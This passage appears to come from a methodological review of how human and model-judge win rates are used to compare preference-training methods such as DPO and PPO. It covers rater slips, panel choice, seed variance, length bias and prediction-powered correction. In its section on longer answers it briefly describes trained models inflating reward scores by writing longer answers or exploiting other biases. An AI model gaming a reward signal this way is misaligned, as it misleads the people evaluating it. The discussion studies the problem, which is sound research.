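The students in the HH study offer another look at self-consistency, because each of them used both formats on the same items. Their raw agreement with themselves was 60%, almost the same as the 59% between different students. The number of outright reversals tells them apart better. Students reversed their own choice on 12% of pairs when the format changed, while two different students picked opposite answers on 19%. Much of the disagreement between people could therefore be inconsistency that each of them would show alone. (The change of format probably caused some of the 12%, so a plain repeat might have produced fewer reversals.)

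### What inconsistency costs

A simple model shows what a 68% repeat rate would do to a win rate. Suppose that each rater has a settled preference on every pair but records the opposite by accident with probability s. A rater makes the same choice twice by recording the true preference both times or by slipping both times:

$$P(\text{same choice}) = (1-s)^2 + s^2$$

Setting this to 0.68 gives s = 0.20, a slip on one judgment in five.

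Now suppose that a share p of settled preferences favours system A. The panel records A when a rater who prefers A doesn't slip and when a rater who prefers B does:

$$\text{recorded win rate} = p(1-s) + (1-p)s = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-2s)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Slips multiply the preference margin by 1 − 2s, which is 0.6 here. If 60% of settled preferences favour A, the panel will record about 56%. Random slips can hide a difference by moving the recorded win rate towards 50%, but they can't reverse it as long as s is below one half.

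The number of judgments needed is inversely proportional to the square of the margin, so multiplying the margin by 0.6 multiplies the number of judgments by 1/0.36, or about 2.8. Detecting the 60% preference with 80% power then takes about 545 independent judgments instead of 196. The table gives the number needed at other repeat rates.

| Same choice on repeat | Slip rate | Margin multiplied by | Judgments multiplied by |
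|---|---|---|---|
| 59% (slight preferences) | 29% | 0.42 | 5.8 |
| 68% (all repeats) | 20% | 0.60 | 2.8 |
| 74% (strong preferences) | 15% | 0.69 | 2.1 |
| 90% (for comparison) | 5% | 0.89 | 1.25 |

If people are less consistent about slight preferences, that inconsistency will distort the results most when a study compares two similar methods, because more of the preferences will be slight.

A team needs the extra judgments only if it states its target win rate in terms of settled preferences. Published win rates already include the effect of raters' slips. If a team expects 55% because earlier panels recorded about 55%, it still needs 785 judgments, and multiplying that number by 2.8 would count the slips twice.

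The same reasoning applies to existing results. If the raters who preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time had chosen against their settled preference in one judgment in five, about 63% of their settled preferences would have favoured DPO. The confidence interval would widen by the same factor as DPO's margin over 50%, so the evidence that any preference exists would be no stronger.

These estimates rely on a retest of only 75 repeated judgments. If the repeats are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the repeat rate is 57% to 77%, so the number of judgments needed could rise by a factor of anywhere from under 2 to about 7. The true uncertainty is larger because only ten people supplied the repeats.

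The study counted a choice as repeated only if the person preferred the same reply again, so switching to "about the same" counted as inconsistent. Ties made up 18% of judgments in the main study. If they were equally common among the repeats, only 14% of repeats were reversals, the slip rate was about 9%, and slips raise the number of judgments needed by a factor of about 1.5 rather than 2.8.

Raters on ordinary dialogue panels could be more or less consistent than the participants in this study. Participants may have remembered some of their first choices, which would make them look more consistent than they were. Their choices should also have been easier because they were judging answers to their own questions, and a language model had selected pairs with large differences. But a preference about the use of personal information may depend more on mood than a preference about how clearly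 an answer explains compound interest does.

The slip model also shows that disagreement between people is weak evidence that their tastes differ. Two people with identical preferences who each slip on one judgment in five will agree only 68% of the time. The volunteers in the DPO study agreed 65% of the time, so in principle slips alone could account for nearly all their disagreement.

### Three teams, three sets of prompts

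Sencar and colleagues report results for each rater and each source of prompts, which few small studies do, so their experiment can help show whether it matters who the raters are.

The researchers wanted a model whose answers follow a framework of Islamic ethics, theology and law. Seven specialists in three teams spent about a year producing roughly 2,800 example answers and 5,400 preference pairs, which the researchers mixed into a much larger set of general training data. The baseline also went through SFT and DPO on the general data, so the study tests the value of the new data rather than comparing training methods.

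Each team's leader then wrote 50 new prompts. All three leaders judged the answers to all 150, without knowing which model had written each one. They could choose either answer, call a tie, or say that both had failed. Across all judgments, the model trained with both kinds of new data beat the baseline in 45.8% of them and lost in 12.7%.

The leaders' win rates differ partly because one leader was stricter. The first leader gave the new model a win on 35% of pairs, the second on 49% and the third on 53%, but the first also said that both answers had failed on 31% of pairs, compared with 14% and 11% for the other two. The table counts ties and joint failures as half a win, which removes most of the effect of this strictness.

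| Rater | Team 1's prompts | Team 2's prompts | Team 3's prompts | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader of team 1 | 81% | 56% | 56% | 64% |
| Leader of team 2 | 81% | 54% | 64% | 67% |
| Leader of team 3 | 83% | 60% | 63% | 69% |
| All three | 82% | 57% | 61% | 67% |

The new model is ahead in every cell. The three leaders' overall win rates are within 5 points of each other, while the rates for the three sets of prompts range from 57% to 82%. In this study, who wrote the prompts mattered much more than who judged the answers. A team that used only its own prompts could have reported a large improvement or a small one, and adding raters would not have shown that the result depended on the prompts.

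The leaders' overall verdicts were this similar even though Fleiss' kappa for the comparison was only 0.15. Strict use of "both fail" lowers kappa because it counts as a separate category, and disagreements about individual prompts partly cancel out in the average. Raters can therefore disagree often about individual prompts and still agree closely about which system is better.

Sencar and colleagues also checked whether leaders judged answers to their own prompts differently. All three did, by a statistically significant amount, but the prompts differed as well as the authorship. It is fairer to compare the author with the other two leaders on the same prompts. On team 1's prompts, the author gave the new model 81% and the others averaged 82%. The figures were 54% and 58% on team 2's prompts, and 63% and 60% on team 3's. Each cell contains only about 50 judgments, so gaps this small could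 easily be noise, and there is no sign that the leaders favoured the new model on their own prompts.

The comparison between the two extended models was much closer. The model with added preference pairs won 28.0% of judgments and lost 20.9%. Treating all 450 judgments as independent would give a p-value of about 0.03, which is significant. The researchers instead took the majority verdict on each prompt, which gave a p-value of 0.17. The first leader chose the model without the extra pairs 16 times and the model with them 15 times, which shows no clear preference, although the researchers describe the direction as the same for all three leaders. With a margin this small, a different choice of three raters could have changed the conclusion.

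These raters had also helped to define the framework, and they trained the model towards it. Their judgments are good evidence that the new model follows the framework better, but weak evidence about what Muslim users in general would prefer. Sencar and colleagues warn against reading the data as a survey of Muslim opinion.

### When the choice of raters changes the result

Ouyang and colleagues compared contractors who had written and ranked the training data with contractors who had produced none of it. Both groups preferred the InstructGPT models at about the same rate, which suggests that involvement in training didn't make raters more favourable. But both groups came from the same vendors, so the result can't show what a wider public would think.

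A panel of similar people can give a precise but misleading result. Suppose 65% of computer scientists' choices favour system A because its answers are compact and technical, while everyone else's choices split evenly. If computer scientists are a tenth of the eventual users, the win rate among users is 51.5%. A panel of computer scientists will record about 65%, however many take part. The statistics in earlier sections can measure how much raters within a panel differ, but not how people the team never recruited would choose.

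The right raters therefore depend on the claim. Specialists make sense when correctness matters and most people couldn't check it. Only the user can judge whether a reply makes good use of their personal details, so the memory study had participants judge answers to their own queries. A general claim that people prefer one method's answers requires raters who resemble the users. Authors are convenient raters for a quick check, but they know which result would support their paper.

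### Do these choices reflect preferences at all?

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that much of the data used to align models doesn't measure settled preferences. They draw on research into opinion surveys, where people often answer questions they have no view on. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many respondents gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question again months later. Other research suggests that people often construct a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

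The paper sorts responses into four kinds. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no preference. A constructed preference is real in the moment but depends on the wording or context. A measurement artefact comes from a failure of the task, such as someone misreading the answer. A genuine preference is stable over time and under rewording.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for cases where one person had rated the same or very similar material more than once. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings that people from many countries gave to chatbot replies, they found 683 such pairs of ratings. In 136 of them (20%), the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person gave the same exchange, a "Hello" followed by a stock greeting, scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

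They then classified 44 inconsistent cases in which the material was exactly the same, and called 25 of them (57%) non-attitudes. That percentage is a share of the inconsistent cases, not of all ratings. It also depends on the researchers' view of which content could give someone a reason to prefer anything. For example, they count a varying score for a greeting as a non-attitude because they think greetings give no such reason.

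In PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people scored how harmful various prompts were, the more consistent half of the annotators gave scores about 13 points higher on average. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. If inconsistency were random noise around a shared opinion, removing it should not have pushed the scores in one direction.

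That finding matters to anyone who builds safety data, but it doesn't carry over directly to win rates, because the annotators scored single prompts rather than choosing between answers. Someone who scores more harshly on some days than others will look inconsistent, but when they choose between two answers, the same mood affects both. Removing annotators at random would also change some close verdicts. People who score almost everything near 100 have little room to be inconsistent, which could explain part of the link between consistency and high harm scores.

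Defenders of current practice reasonably reply that unstable preferences make a study less sensitive but don't make it wrong, and Ghafouri and colleagues partly accept this. A win rate averages the probability of each choice, so preferences don't have to be fixed. If someone picks answer A in 75% of contexts and B in the rest, they have a weak preference for A, and the win rate measures it correctly. Raters with no view at all would choose at random, which pulls the result towards 50% in the same way as slips do. Ghafouri and colleagues also grant that people probably do have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better.

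The reply works as long as the instability doesn't systematically favor one system. It fails if raters without a real preference choose by some feature that is more common in one system's answers, such as a confident tone. A method could then win most of the undecided judgments without writing better answers. Shuffling the order of the answers can't prevent this, because such habits depend on the text, not its position. Ghafouri and colleagues show a directional effect for harm scores, but it is an open question whether pairwise choices between chatbot answers have a similar one.

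Screening raters by background is unlikely to produce a more consistent panel. In the PluriHarms data, demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in how consistent people were. A team would have to measure consistency directly by repeating some items.

Even a perfectly consistent panel can measure the wrong thing. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean supportive. If each applies the same reading to every pair, repeating items would show both raters to be reliable. Dsouza and Kovatchev deliberately left "quality" undefined so that their students would interpret it for themselves, which suits a study of disagreement. But if a panel of three has the same freedom, the winning method may depend on how two people interpret one word. A team can learn how raters interpret the criterion by asking them to explain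 a few of their choices.

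## Does a higher win rate show that the training method is better?

A higher win rate doesn't by itself show that the training method is better, because raters compare two checkpoints rather than the methods that produced them. If 1,000 people prefer the DPO checkpoint's answers to the PPO checkpoint's, that is excellent evidence about those two checkpoints. But something other than the choice of method may have caused the preference, and asking another 1,000 people wouldn't reveal it.

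Whether a higher win rate shows that the training method is better matters when a paper recommends a method, because readers will use that method on other models and other data. A company that has two finished models and wants to release the better one doesn't need to answer this question.

### Sampling settings

In the DPO paper's human study, PPO at temperature 1 won 17% of comparisons against PPO at temperature 0, a far larger gap than the one between PPO and DPO.

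The best temperatures (0.25 for DPO and 0 for PPO) came from earlier tests, in which Rafailov and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with summaries written by people. At temperature 0, DPO won about 61% of the time and PPO about 57%. At high temperatures, PPO could do as badly as the model it started from, while DPO's performance dropped much less. The gap between the same two checkpoints was about 4 points at temperature 0 and much wider at high temperatures.

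Comparing each method at its best temperature seems fairest, since anyone who runs the model can set the temperature, but the best temperature can change with the task. When the team gave the models news articles instead of forum posts, DPO won 36% of comparisons at temperature 0 and 31% at 0.25. Researchers should choose temperatures using prompts that resemble the test prompts but are not part of the test, because picking the best of several settings on the test itself inflates the result. DPO's steadiness across temperatures is an advantage, but it doesn't show that DPO writes better answers at the best setting.

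### How good was the PPO model?

A win over PPO is weak evidence that a training method is better if the PPO model was badly trained. On Anthropic HH, a public PPO model with about 6 billion parameters failed to beat an untuned model with 2.8 billion. That result looks more like a sign of a weak checkpoint than of a limit of PPO.

For dialogue, Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with best-of-128 sampling instead of PPO. Best-of-128 sampling selects responses using the same reward as PPO but skips the reinforcement learning, the part of PPO most likely to go wrong. It could do better or worse than a well-trained PPO model, so we can't tell from the dialogue results how DPO compares with PPO.

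Xu and colleagues tested how much PPO's training details matter by adding three changes one at a time. They first rescaled the training signal by normalising advantages, then used larger batches (512 answers by default, up from 64), and finally let the starting model used as the reference update slowly.

The table shows the results on dialogue and on APPS, a set of programming problems. The dialogue scores come from the OpenAssistant reward model, which was not used in training. The coding scores are the share of introductory problems solved within five attempts.

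| Model | HH dialogue, reward score | APPS, problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, before PPO | 0.532 | 38.6% |
| Basic PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% |
| With normalised advantages | 0.716 | 38.1% |
| With larger batches as well | 0.716 | 42.3% |
| With a moving reference as well | 0.718 | 44.4% |

The three changes to PPO decide the result on coding but hardly matter on HH dialogue. Basic PPO did much worse than the SFT model on coding, so a team that stopped there could have concluded that PPO damages coding ability. On HH, basic PPO was already well ahead of DPO, which scored 0.611, and the three changes together added only 0.012 to PPO's score. Xu and colleagues make a good case that poor training can hide PPO's strengths, but these changes don't explain its lead on dialogue.

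A different value of one setting, β, could have removed most of PPO's lead. Xu and colleagues set β, which limits drift from the starting model, to 0.1 for both methods. When they raised it to 0.2, PPO's score fell from 0.718 to 0.629, while DPO's fell only from 0.611 to 0.597.

The reward score is also a poor guide to how often people would notice the difference. PPO and DPO were almost level when GPT-4 compared each model with the preferred answers in HH. PPO had 57 wins and 22 losses, and DPO had 55 wins and 24 losses.

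### Training data and starting model

The choice of training data also changed the gap between PPO and DPO. When Xu and colleagues trained on only the "helpful-base" part of HH, PPO scored 0.602 and DPO 0.544, a gap of 0.058. On the full dataset, PPO scored 0.718 and DPO 0.615, a gap of 0.103, which is nearly twice as large.

The same team tested DPO and PPO on SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. Starting from a general SFT model, DPO gave safe answers 55% of the time and PPO over 99%. Further fine-tuning on safe answers before DPO raised DPO's rate to 72%. Removing the training pairs in which both answers were safe or both were unsafe then raised it to 96%. PPO trained on similarly filtered data reached 95%, although it seems to have started from a different model. The initial 44-point gap had disappeared, but both models now scored poorly on helpfulness.

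DPO may be more sensitive than RLHF to the quality of its data because it trains directly on the stored answers, even when the preferred one is only the better of two bad ones. RLHF uses those answers only to learn a scoring rule. Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues tested this with a small language model of 160 million parameters in *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (2024). In their high-quality dataset, each preferred answer was the best of 16. In the mixed dataset, half the preferred answers were only the better of two. Over five training runs, DPO did worse when trained on the mixed data, while RLHF did about equally well with both datasets.

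A comparison on HH, where many preferred answers are poor, could therefore favour PPO for reasons that wouldn't apply to a cleaner dataset.

### What if the team trained both models again?

Two training runs that differ only in their random seed produce different models. The seed affects the order of the training examples and, in some setups, the initial values of newly added weights. A method may therefore win a comparison with one seed that it would lose with most others.

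Morimura and colleagues trained a model with DPO three times on the helpful part of the HH dataset and had GPT-4o compare each resulting model with the SFT model it started from. The average win rate was 54.3%, with a standard error of 1.5 points across the runs. This gives a rough estimate of 2.6 points (1.5 × √3) for the standard deviation of the win rate between single runs.

This variation adds to the sampling error from earlier sections. If a team trains K models with each method and collects n independent judgments in total, the variance of a head-to-head win rate near 50% is about

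$$\frac{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}{K} + \frac{0.25}{n}$$

where σ_A and σ_B are the standard deviations between runs of the two methods. More judgments shrink only the second term. The table gives the resulting standard error in points, if both methods vary as much as DPO did in that study.

| Runs per method | 100 judgments | 800 judgments | Unlimited judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.2 | 4.1 | 3.7 |
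| 3 | 5.4 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 5.3 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 2.1 | 1.2 |

If a team trains each method only once, the 95% interval for the win rate extends at least about 7 points either side, however many judgments the team collects. With 800 judgments, training each method three times narrows the interval more than any number of additional raters would, but with 100, sampling error is so large that extra training runs barely help.

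The 58% win rate for DPO over PPO came from one checkpoint of each. If those models varied between training runs as much as the ones on HH, the interval for the methods would run from about 49% to 67%, before allowing for differences between raters. The standard deviation used for this interval comes from another task and another model, and it is very uncertain because it was estimated from three runs.

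Other studies report anything from negligible to large variation:

- *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) found standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.5 points across three seeds, next to gains of about 4 points over ordinary DPO. Variation that small couldn't explain the gains.
- *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compared its new method, GAPO, with an existing one, SimPO, on a benchmark with a model judge. The win rates over three seeds were 38.2% (standard deviation 0.5) and 33.8% (1.4). The experimenters reported the seed they had used while developing the method separately, which is good practice because they may have tuned the method to suit that seed.
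- *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that variation between runs was roughly twice the sampling error of a 1,000-question test. The test measured accuracy, not preference. Its experimenters admit that they had been comparing training recipes without ever checking whether the same recipe would give the same score twice.

With a range this wide, a team can't safely borrow a figure from someone else's paper. It has to repeat its own runs.

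### Does the ranking hold at other model sizes?

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) is the most extensive controlled comparison, with about 240 training runs. Li trained models from one family, Qwen 2.5, at four sizes from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and kept the software and most of the setup the same across methods. The main scores measure accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rather than human preferences. They can show how unstable a ranking of methods can be, but not which method people would prefer.

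Li trained 20 versions of DPO, including the original, at 1.5 billion parameters with five seeds each. After correction for multiple comparisons, only SimPO differed significantly from ordinary DPO, and it was 11.5 points worse. SimPO drops DPO's frozen copy of the starting model and averages an answer's log-probability over its length. Each version ran on default settings, so tuning might have helped some of them.

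Li's experiment rules out very large improvements from changing the loss function, but it could have missed useful ones, so it doesn't support Li's conclusion that the gains are negligible. The best variant, ORPO, scored 4.1 points above DPO, though the p-value of 0.013 missed the corrected threshold of 0.0026. With five runs per variant and a standard deviation of about 2 points, a test at that threshold has 80% power only for differences of roughly 7 points or more. Li puts this minimum at 1 point, which is too optimistic.

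Li also found that the software hadn't passed the seed to the part that orders the training data, so many supposedly separate runs were identical. For 12 of the 20 variants, all five runs ended with exactly the same training loss, so it isn't clear what the reported spread in their accuracy represents. Li fixed the bug and retrained five main methods at 1.5 billion parameters with three seeds each. DPO's score had been 51.2% for every seed, and after retraining it averaged 49.1%.

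The ranking of those methods changed with model size. The table shows accuracy at two sizes. Strict marking requires the answer in a set format, and lenient marking also accepts correct answers in other formats.

| Method | 1.5 billion, strict | 7 billion, strict | 7 billion, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.4% | 76.4% | 80.3% |
| IPO | 52.2% | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| KTO | 51.2% | 80.2% | 82.5% |
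| DPO | 49.1% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 85.8% | 81.0% |

Under strict marking, SimPO goes from worst at the smaller model size to best at the larger one, and SFT goes from best to worst. Under lenient marking, SimPO ranks fourth at the larger size, so much of its rise came from better formatting. SFT and DPO switch order under both kinds of marking. Li didn't repeat the 7-billion-parameter runs after fixing a bug, so each of those scores effectively comes from one run.

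The gap between methods can also depend on the test. At 1.5 billion parameters, the scores of five methods spanned 19 points on GSM8K, the task the models were trained for, but only about half a point on a harder maths test. If the same is true of dialogue, a win on HH prompts by a model trained on HH may not carry over to what other users ask.

### Longer answers

Preference training tends to make answers longer, and longer answers tend to win comparisons. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a theoretical review, describes a length bias in human annotators and reward models, which favour longer answers even at equal quality. In RLHF, the reward model learns this bias from the human choices, and the language model can then raise its score by writing longer answers.

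DPO has a similar problem because an answer's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its words. If training raises the probability of every word by 1%, g(y) in the DPO loss rises by about 1 for a 100-word answer and by about 2 for a 200-word one. Small changes per word therefore reduce the loss faster in pairs where the preferred answer is longer. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) examined the loss on 1,000 training pairs and concluded that DPO prioritizes such pairs.

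The amount by which training lengthens answers varies. *BA-DPO* (2026) trained models on the human-labeled dataset MultiPref. DPO made answers 96 tokens (words or parts of words) longer than the starting model's at 0.5 billion parameters, and 68 longer at 8 billion. At the larger size, a model judge ranked all the methods in order of answer length. The paper's own method wrote shorter answers than DPO and scored lower (6.1 versus DPO's 6.5), but *BA-DPO* reports that this difference can't be separated from the change in length.

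A length-controlled win rate estimates what would happen if both systems wrote answers of equal length. In its simplest form, the analyst fits a regression to the judgments:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{A preferred})}{P(\text{B preferred})} = \theta + \varphi \times (\text{length of A} - \text{length of B})$$

The analyst then sets the length difference to zero and converts θ back into a win rate. Suppose A wins 60% of the time, which is a log-odds of 0.41, and its answers are always 100 words longer. If the regression finds that 100 extra words add 0.30 to the log-odds, 0.11 remains, for a length-controlled win rate of about 53%. (The lengths have to vary from prompt to prompt for the regression to estimate φ at all.)

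Adjusting win rates for answer length can change which method comes out ahead. *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization* (2025) reports a raw win rate of 47.6% for its method in one setting, lower than some methods that produced longer answers. After the adjustment, its method had the highest win rate, at 53.4%.

Adjusting win rates for answer length is an imperfect correction. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), one model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval ranged from 23% to 29% when it was told to write shorter or longer answers. A complete correction would have left the rate nearly unchanged. The paper also argues that when training suppresses one bias, such as length, the model may exploit another instead. Headings, bold text and a confident tone could influence raters as length can.

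Length control can remove a real difference in quality, since a longer answer is sometimes better because it includes a step that the shorter one left out. The raw win rate is the right figure for showing which answers people prefer as written, whatever their reasons. A team that claims a method improves content should also report answer lengths and a length-controlled win rate. If the method wins only because its answers are longer, asking the other model for longer answers is a simpler alternative.

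### Evidence about methods

To support a claim about methods, a team has to treat the training run as the unit of analysis, as earlier sections did with the rater. Suppose a team trains three models with DPO and three with PPO, pairs them off, and finds that the DPO model wins 54%, 57% and 60% of judgments in the three pairs. The average is 57%, and the 95% interval based on those three figures runs from just under 50% to just over 64%. The team could not calculate this interval from a single pair, however many people judged it.

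*The MultiBERTs* (2021), a study of an earlier kind of language model, proposes resampling both training runs and test items, so that the result reflects both sources of uncertainty. For a human panel, the analyst would also resample raters. Resampling understates the variation between runs when there are only two or three, as it does with raters.

A team can add training runs without collecting more judgments, for example by dividing 300 judgments among three pairs of checkpoints. The extra training can also be inexpensive. A DPO run in Li's study took about 20 minutes on one processor at 1.5 billion parameters and about six hours at 7 billion, and Li estimates that the whole project cost around $705. Training larger models, or training them with PPO, costs much more, and rankings from models small enough to retrain cheaply may not hold for larger ones.

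Both methods also need equal tuning effort, meaning a similar budget for trying out settings, the same rule for picking the best one, and a separate set of prompts to pick it on. In an experiment on writing positive film reviews, Rafailov and colleagues trained 22 models with different settings across several methods and plotted each model's reward against its drift from the starting model. DPO did better than PPO along the whole curve, which is stronger evidence than a win at one chosen setting. They could do this because an automatic classifier supplied the true reward. With human raters, comparing 22 models would require thousands of judgments.

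Finally, a general claim requires testing on more than one base model. Ten seeds on the same 7-billion-parameter model show how reliably a method works on that model, but not whether it would also win on a model of another size or from another developer. Li's reversal between SFT and DPO happened even within a single model family.

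## Can a model judge make up for a small panel?

A model judge can add a little to the evidence from a small panel, but it can't replace the panel. If a judge agrees with people on 75% of close comparisons, the best way of combining the two makes 100 human judgments about as informative as 133. A judge used alone produces a win rate that looks precise but may be wrong by more than the difference between the methods.

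### How a model judge works

A model judge is a language model that receives a prompt and two answers and picks one. In the DPO paper's dialogue experiment, GPT-4 had to write a one-sentence comparison of the two responses and then only "A" or "B" on a new line, which a script can count. The later study that favoured PPO used the same instruction.

Model judges became the default because a team can collect thousands of judgments cheaply, without recruiting anyone. With 10,000 independent judgments, the 95% interval around a win rate near 50% is about ±1 percentage point, compared with about ±10 points for 100 human judgments.

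But that narrow interval covers only sampling error, which is how much the figure might change with different prompts. It doesn't cover how far the judge's choices differ from people's, so extra judgments from a biased judge can make a wrong conclusion look more certain. Suppose people like two systems equally, but the judge picks one of them 54% of the time. With 100 judgments, a test that treats its choices as people's finds a significant difference about 13% of the time. With 1,000 it does so 72% of the time, and with 10,000 almost always.

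### Order bias

Like people, model judges can favour an answer because of its position. The DPO study dealt with this by showing each pair once, in random order. The study that favoured PPO had GPT-4 judge each pair twice, with the answers swapped the second time, and recorded a tie if the two verdicts conflicted. GPT-4 could only reply "A" or "B", so every tie was a pair on which its verdict changed. This happened on 28 of 100 pairs for PPO against DPO, and on 36 of 100 for PPO against iterated DPO. (Some of those changes may have been random and not caused by position.)

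A third option is to discard the pairs on which the verdict changes with the order, as *From Weights to Words* (2026) does when it uses a model to compare options on a single quality. Suppose a judge picks system A in both orders on 48 of 100 pairs, picks B in both orders on 32, and changes its pick with the order on the other 20. Counting those 20 as ties gives A a win rate of 58%, and discarding them gives 60%. Showing each pair once in random order also gives 58% on average and needs half as many calls, but the result is noisier.

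As with human raters, none of these options removes a bias that depends on the text itself, such as a preference for longer answers.

### A judge can agree with people and still get the win rate wrong

Researchers usually check a model judge by measuring how often it makes the same choice as a person on the same item. But a paper's main claim rests on the overall win rate, and a judge can match people closely on individual items but not on the win rate, or the reverse.

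The DPO study used both people and GPT-4 as judges, and the table compares the win rates against PPO at temperature 0 from each. GPT-4 judged under two instructions, a simple one and a concise one, which added that a good summary leaves out irrelevant details.

| | DPO | SFT | PPO, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate, people | 58% | 43% | 17% |
| Win rate, GPT-4, simple instruction | 47% | 27% | 13% |
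| Win rate, GPT-4, concise instruction | 54% | 32% | 12% |
| GPT-4 agrees with a person, simple | 70% | 77% | 86% |
| GPT-4 agrees with a person, concise | 67% | 79% | 85% |
| Two people agree | 65% | not measured | 87% |

GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as they agreed with each other, and the team concluded that it was a reasonable stand-in for human raters. But the win rate it gave SFT was 11 or 16 points lower than the one people gave. PPO clearly beat SFT in GPT-4's judgments, whereas the human judgments didn't settle whether SFT was as good as PPO.

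The two measures differ because agreement counts all disagreements, while the win rate depends only on how far they lean one way:

$$\text{judge's win rate} - \text{people's win rate} = P(\text{only the judge picks A}) - P(\text{only the person picks A})$$

With the concise instruction, GPT-4 and people disagreed on 21% of the SFT judgments. If those disagreements had split evenly, the two win rates would have matched. The 11-point gap between their SFT win rates means that the person chose SFT and GPT-4 chose PPO on about 16% of the judgments, and the reverse on about 5%. That is roughly 20 judgments against 6, a split that would arise by chance about 1% of the time if the judgments were independent.

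A model judge can agree with people more often and still produce a win rate further from theirs. When comparing DPO with PPO, GPT-4 agreed with people slightly more often under the simple instruction than under the concise one, but its win rate was much further from theirs.

A judge can also go wrong by being too consistent. Suppose that on every prompt, 60% of people prefer system A's answer, and the judge always picks the answer most people prefer. The judge agrees with a random person 60% of the time, more often than two random people agree (52%). But its win rate for A is 100%, while the human win rate is 60%. This may partly explain why GPT-4's figures for SFT and for PPO at temperature 1 were further from 50% than people's were.

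A model judge can also estimate the win rate accurately while agreeing only modestly with people on individual items. In the study that favoured PPO, GPT-4 and people agreed on only 60% of HH items when comparing PPO with DPO. Counting ties as half a win, PPO's win rate was 56% with GPT-4 as judge and 58% with people. Against iterated DPO, agreement was 61%, and PPO's win rate was 54% with GPT-4 and 52.5% with people.

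Fu and colleagues found something similar with a newer judge, GPT-5-nano, on the 200 HH pairs that two of the paper's authors had rated. The judge gave the PPO model a win rate of 68.5%, close to the authors' 70% and 71.5%. It agreed with each author on about 75% of pairs, slightly less often than they agreed with each other. This is encouraging, but 200 pairs are too few to measure a judge's bias precisely. When the judge and a rater disagree on a quarter of the pairs, the 95% interval for the difference between their win rates could be up to 7 points either side. A bias of 5 points would be easy to miss, and that is as large as the whole effect in many comparisons of methods.

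### Are newer judges better?

The GPT-4 results date from 2023 and 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, but agreement with individual human choices is still far from perfect. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 judged pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, and it matched the visitor's vote 68.3% of the time. That is close to GPT-4's figure for DPO against PPO, but the prompts, answers and raters all differ, so the similarity doesn't show that model judges haven't improved.

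Disagreement among people may be the main limit on how often a model judge can match human votes. If 70% of people would prefer one answer in a pair, no judge can match more than 70% of votes on that pair on average. A judge's agreement rate therefore needs to be reported with the rate at which people agree with each other on the same items.

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) made such a comparison for a different task, text classification. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, 13 language models classified 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. The three researchers, all doctoral students in political science, classified the same texts under the same written rules, as did 165 crowdworkers. Except for one older, weaker model, the models agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. The crowdworkers agreed with the researchers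 less often. The models disagreed with one another mostly on the texts that divided the researchers.

This is good evidence that recent models can apply a written rule about as consistently as careful people can. But there is no such rule for choosing the better of two chatbot replies, and agreement on single texts doesn't show whether the remaining errors cancel out when the judgments are averaged.

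### Correcting the judge with human labels

A team can combine its panel with a model judge by using prediction-powered inference, which *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) traces to work by Angelopoulos and colleagues in 2023. The judge assesses every item, people assess a random subset, and the subset shows how far the judge's average is from the human average.

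In its simplest form, the estimate is the judge's average over the items that people didn't rate, plus the average human-minus-judge difference on the items they did. Suppose a team has 1,000 prompts and people rate 100 of them. The judge prefers system A on 62% of the other 900. On the 100 shared prompts, the judge prefers A on 63% and people prefer it on 57%, so the judge overstates A's win rate by 6 points. The corrected win rate is 62 − 6 = 56%.

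A more general version gives the judge a weight, λ. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, apply it to machine translation, and the same formula works for win rates:

$$\hat{p} = \lambda\,\bar{j}_{\text{rest}} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(h_i - \lambda j_i\right) = \bar{h} + \lambda\left(\bar{j}_{\text{rest}} - \bar{j}_{\text{shared}}\right)$$

Here h is 1 if the person prefers A and 0 if not, j is the same for the judge, and n is the number of items that both assess. A bar marks an average over either the shared items or the rest.

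In the right-hand form, the estimate starts from the human win rate and moves only if the judge's average for A is unusually high or low on the shared items. In the example, that average was one point higher on the shared items than on the rest, which suggests that people happened to get prompts that slightly favoured A. A general bias towards A raises both of the judge's averages and cancels out. For any fixed λ, the estimate is right on average even if the judge is badly biased.

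With N items that only the judge assesses and the best choice of λ, the variance is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\left(1 - r^2\,\frac{N}{n+N}\right), \qquad \lambda = \frac{\text{Cov}(h,j)}{(1+n/N)\,\text{Var}(j)}$$

where r is the correlation between the human and judge choices on the same item. The first factor is the variance from the human labels alone, and the second is the share that remains after adding the judge. Even unlimited judge labels can't reduce that share below 1 − r².

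### How much the correction gains

If people and the judge each pick answer A over answer B half the time, the correlation r between their choices depends only on how often they agree. If they agree with probability a, then r = 2a − 1. At 75% agreement, r is 0.5 and r² is 0.25, so unlimited judge labels remove a quarter of the variance in the estimate. With those labels, 100 human judgments give the same precision as 100/0.75, or about 133, human judgments alone.

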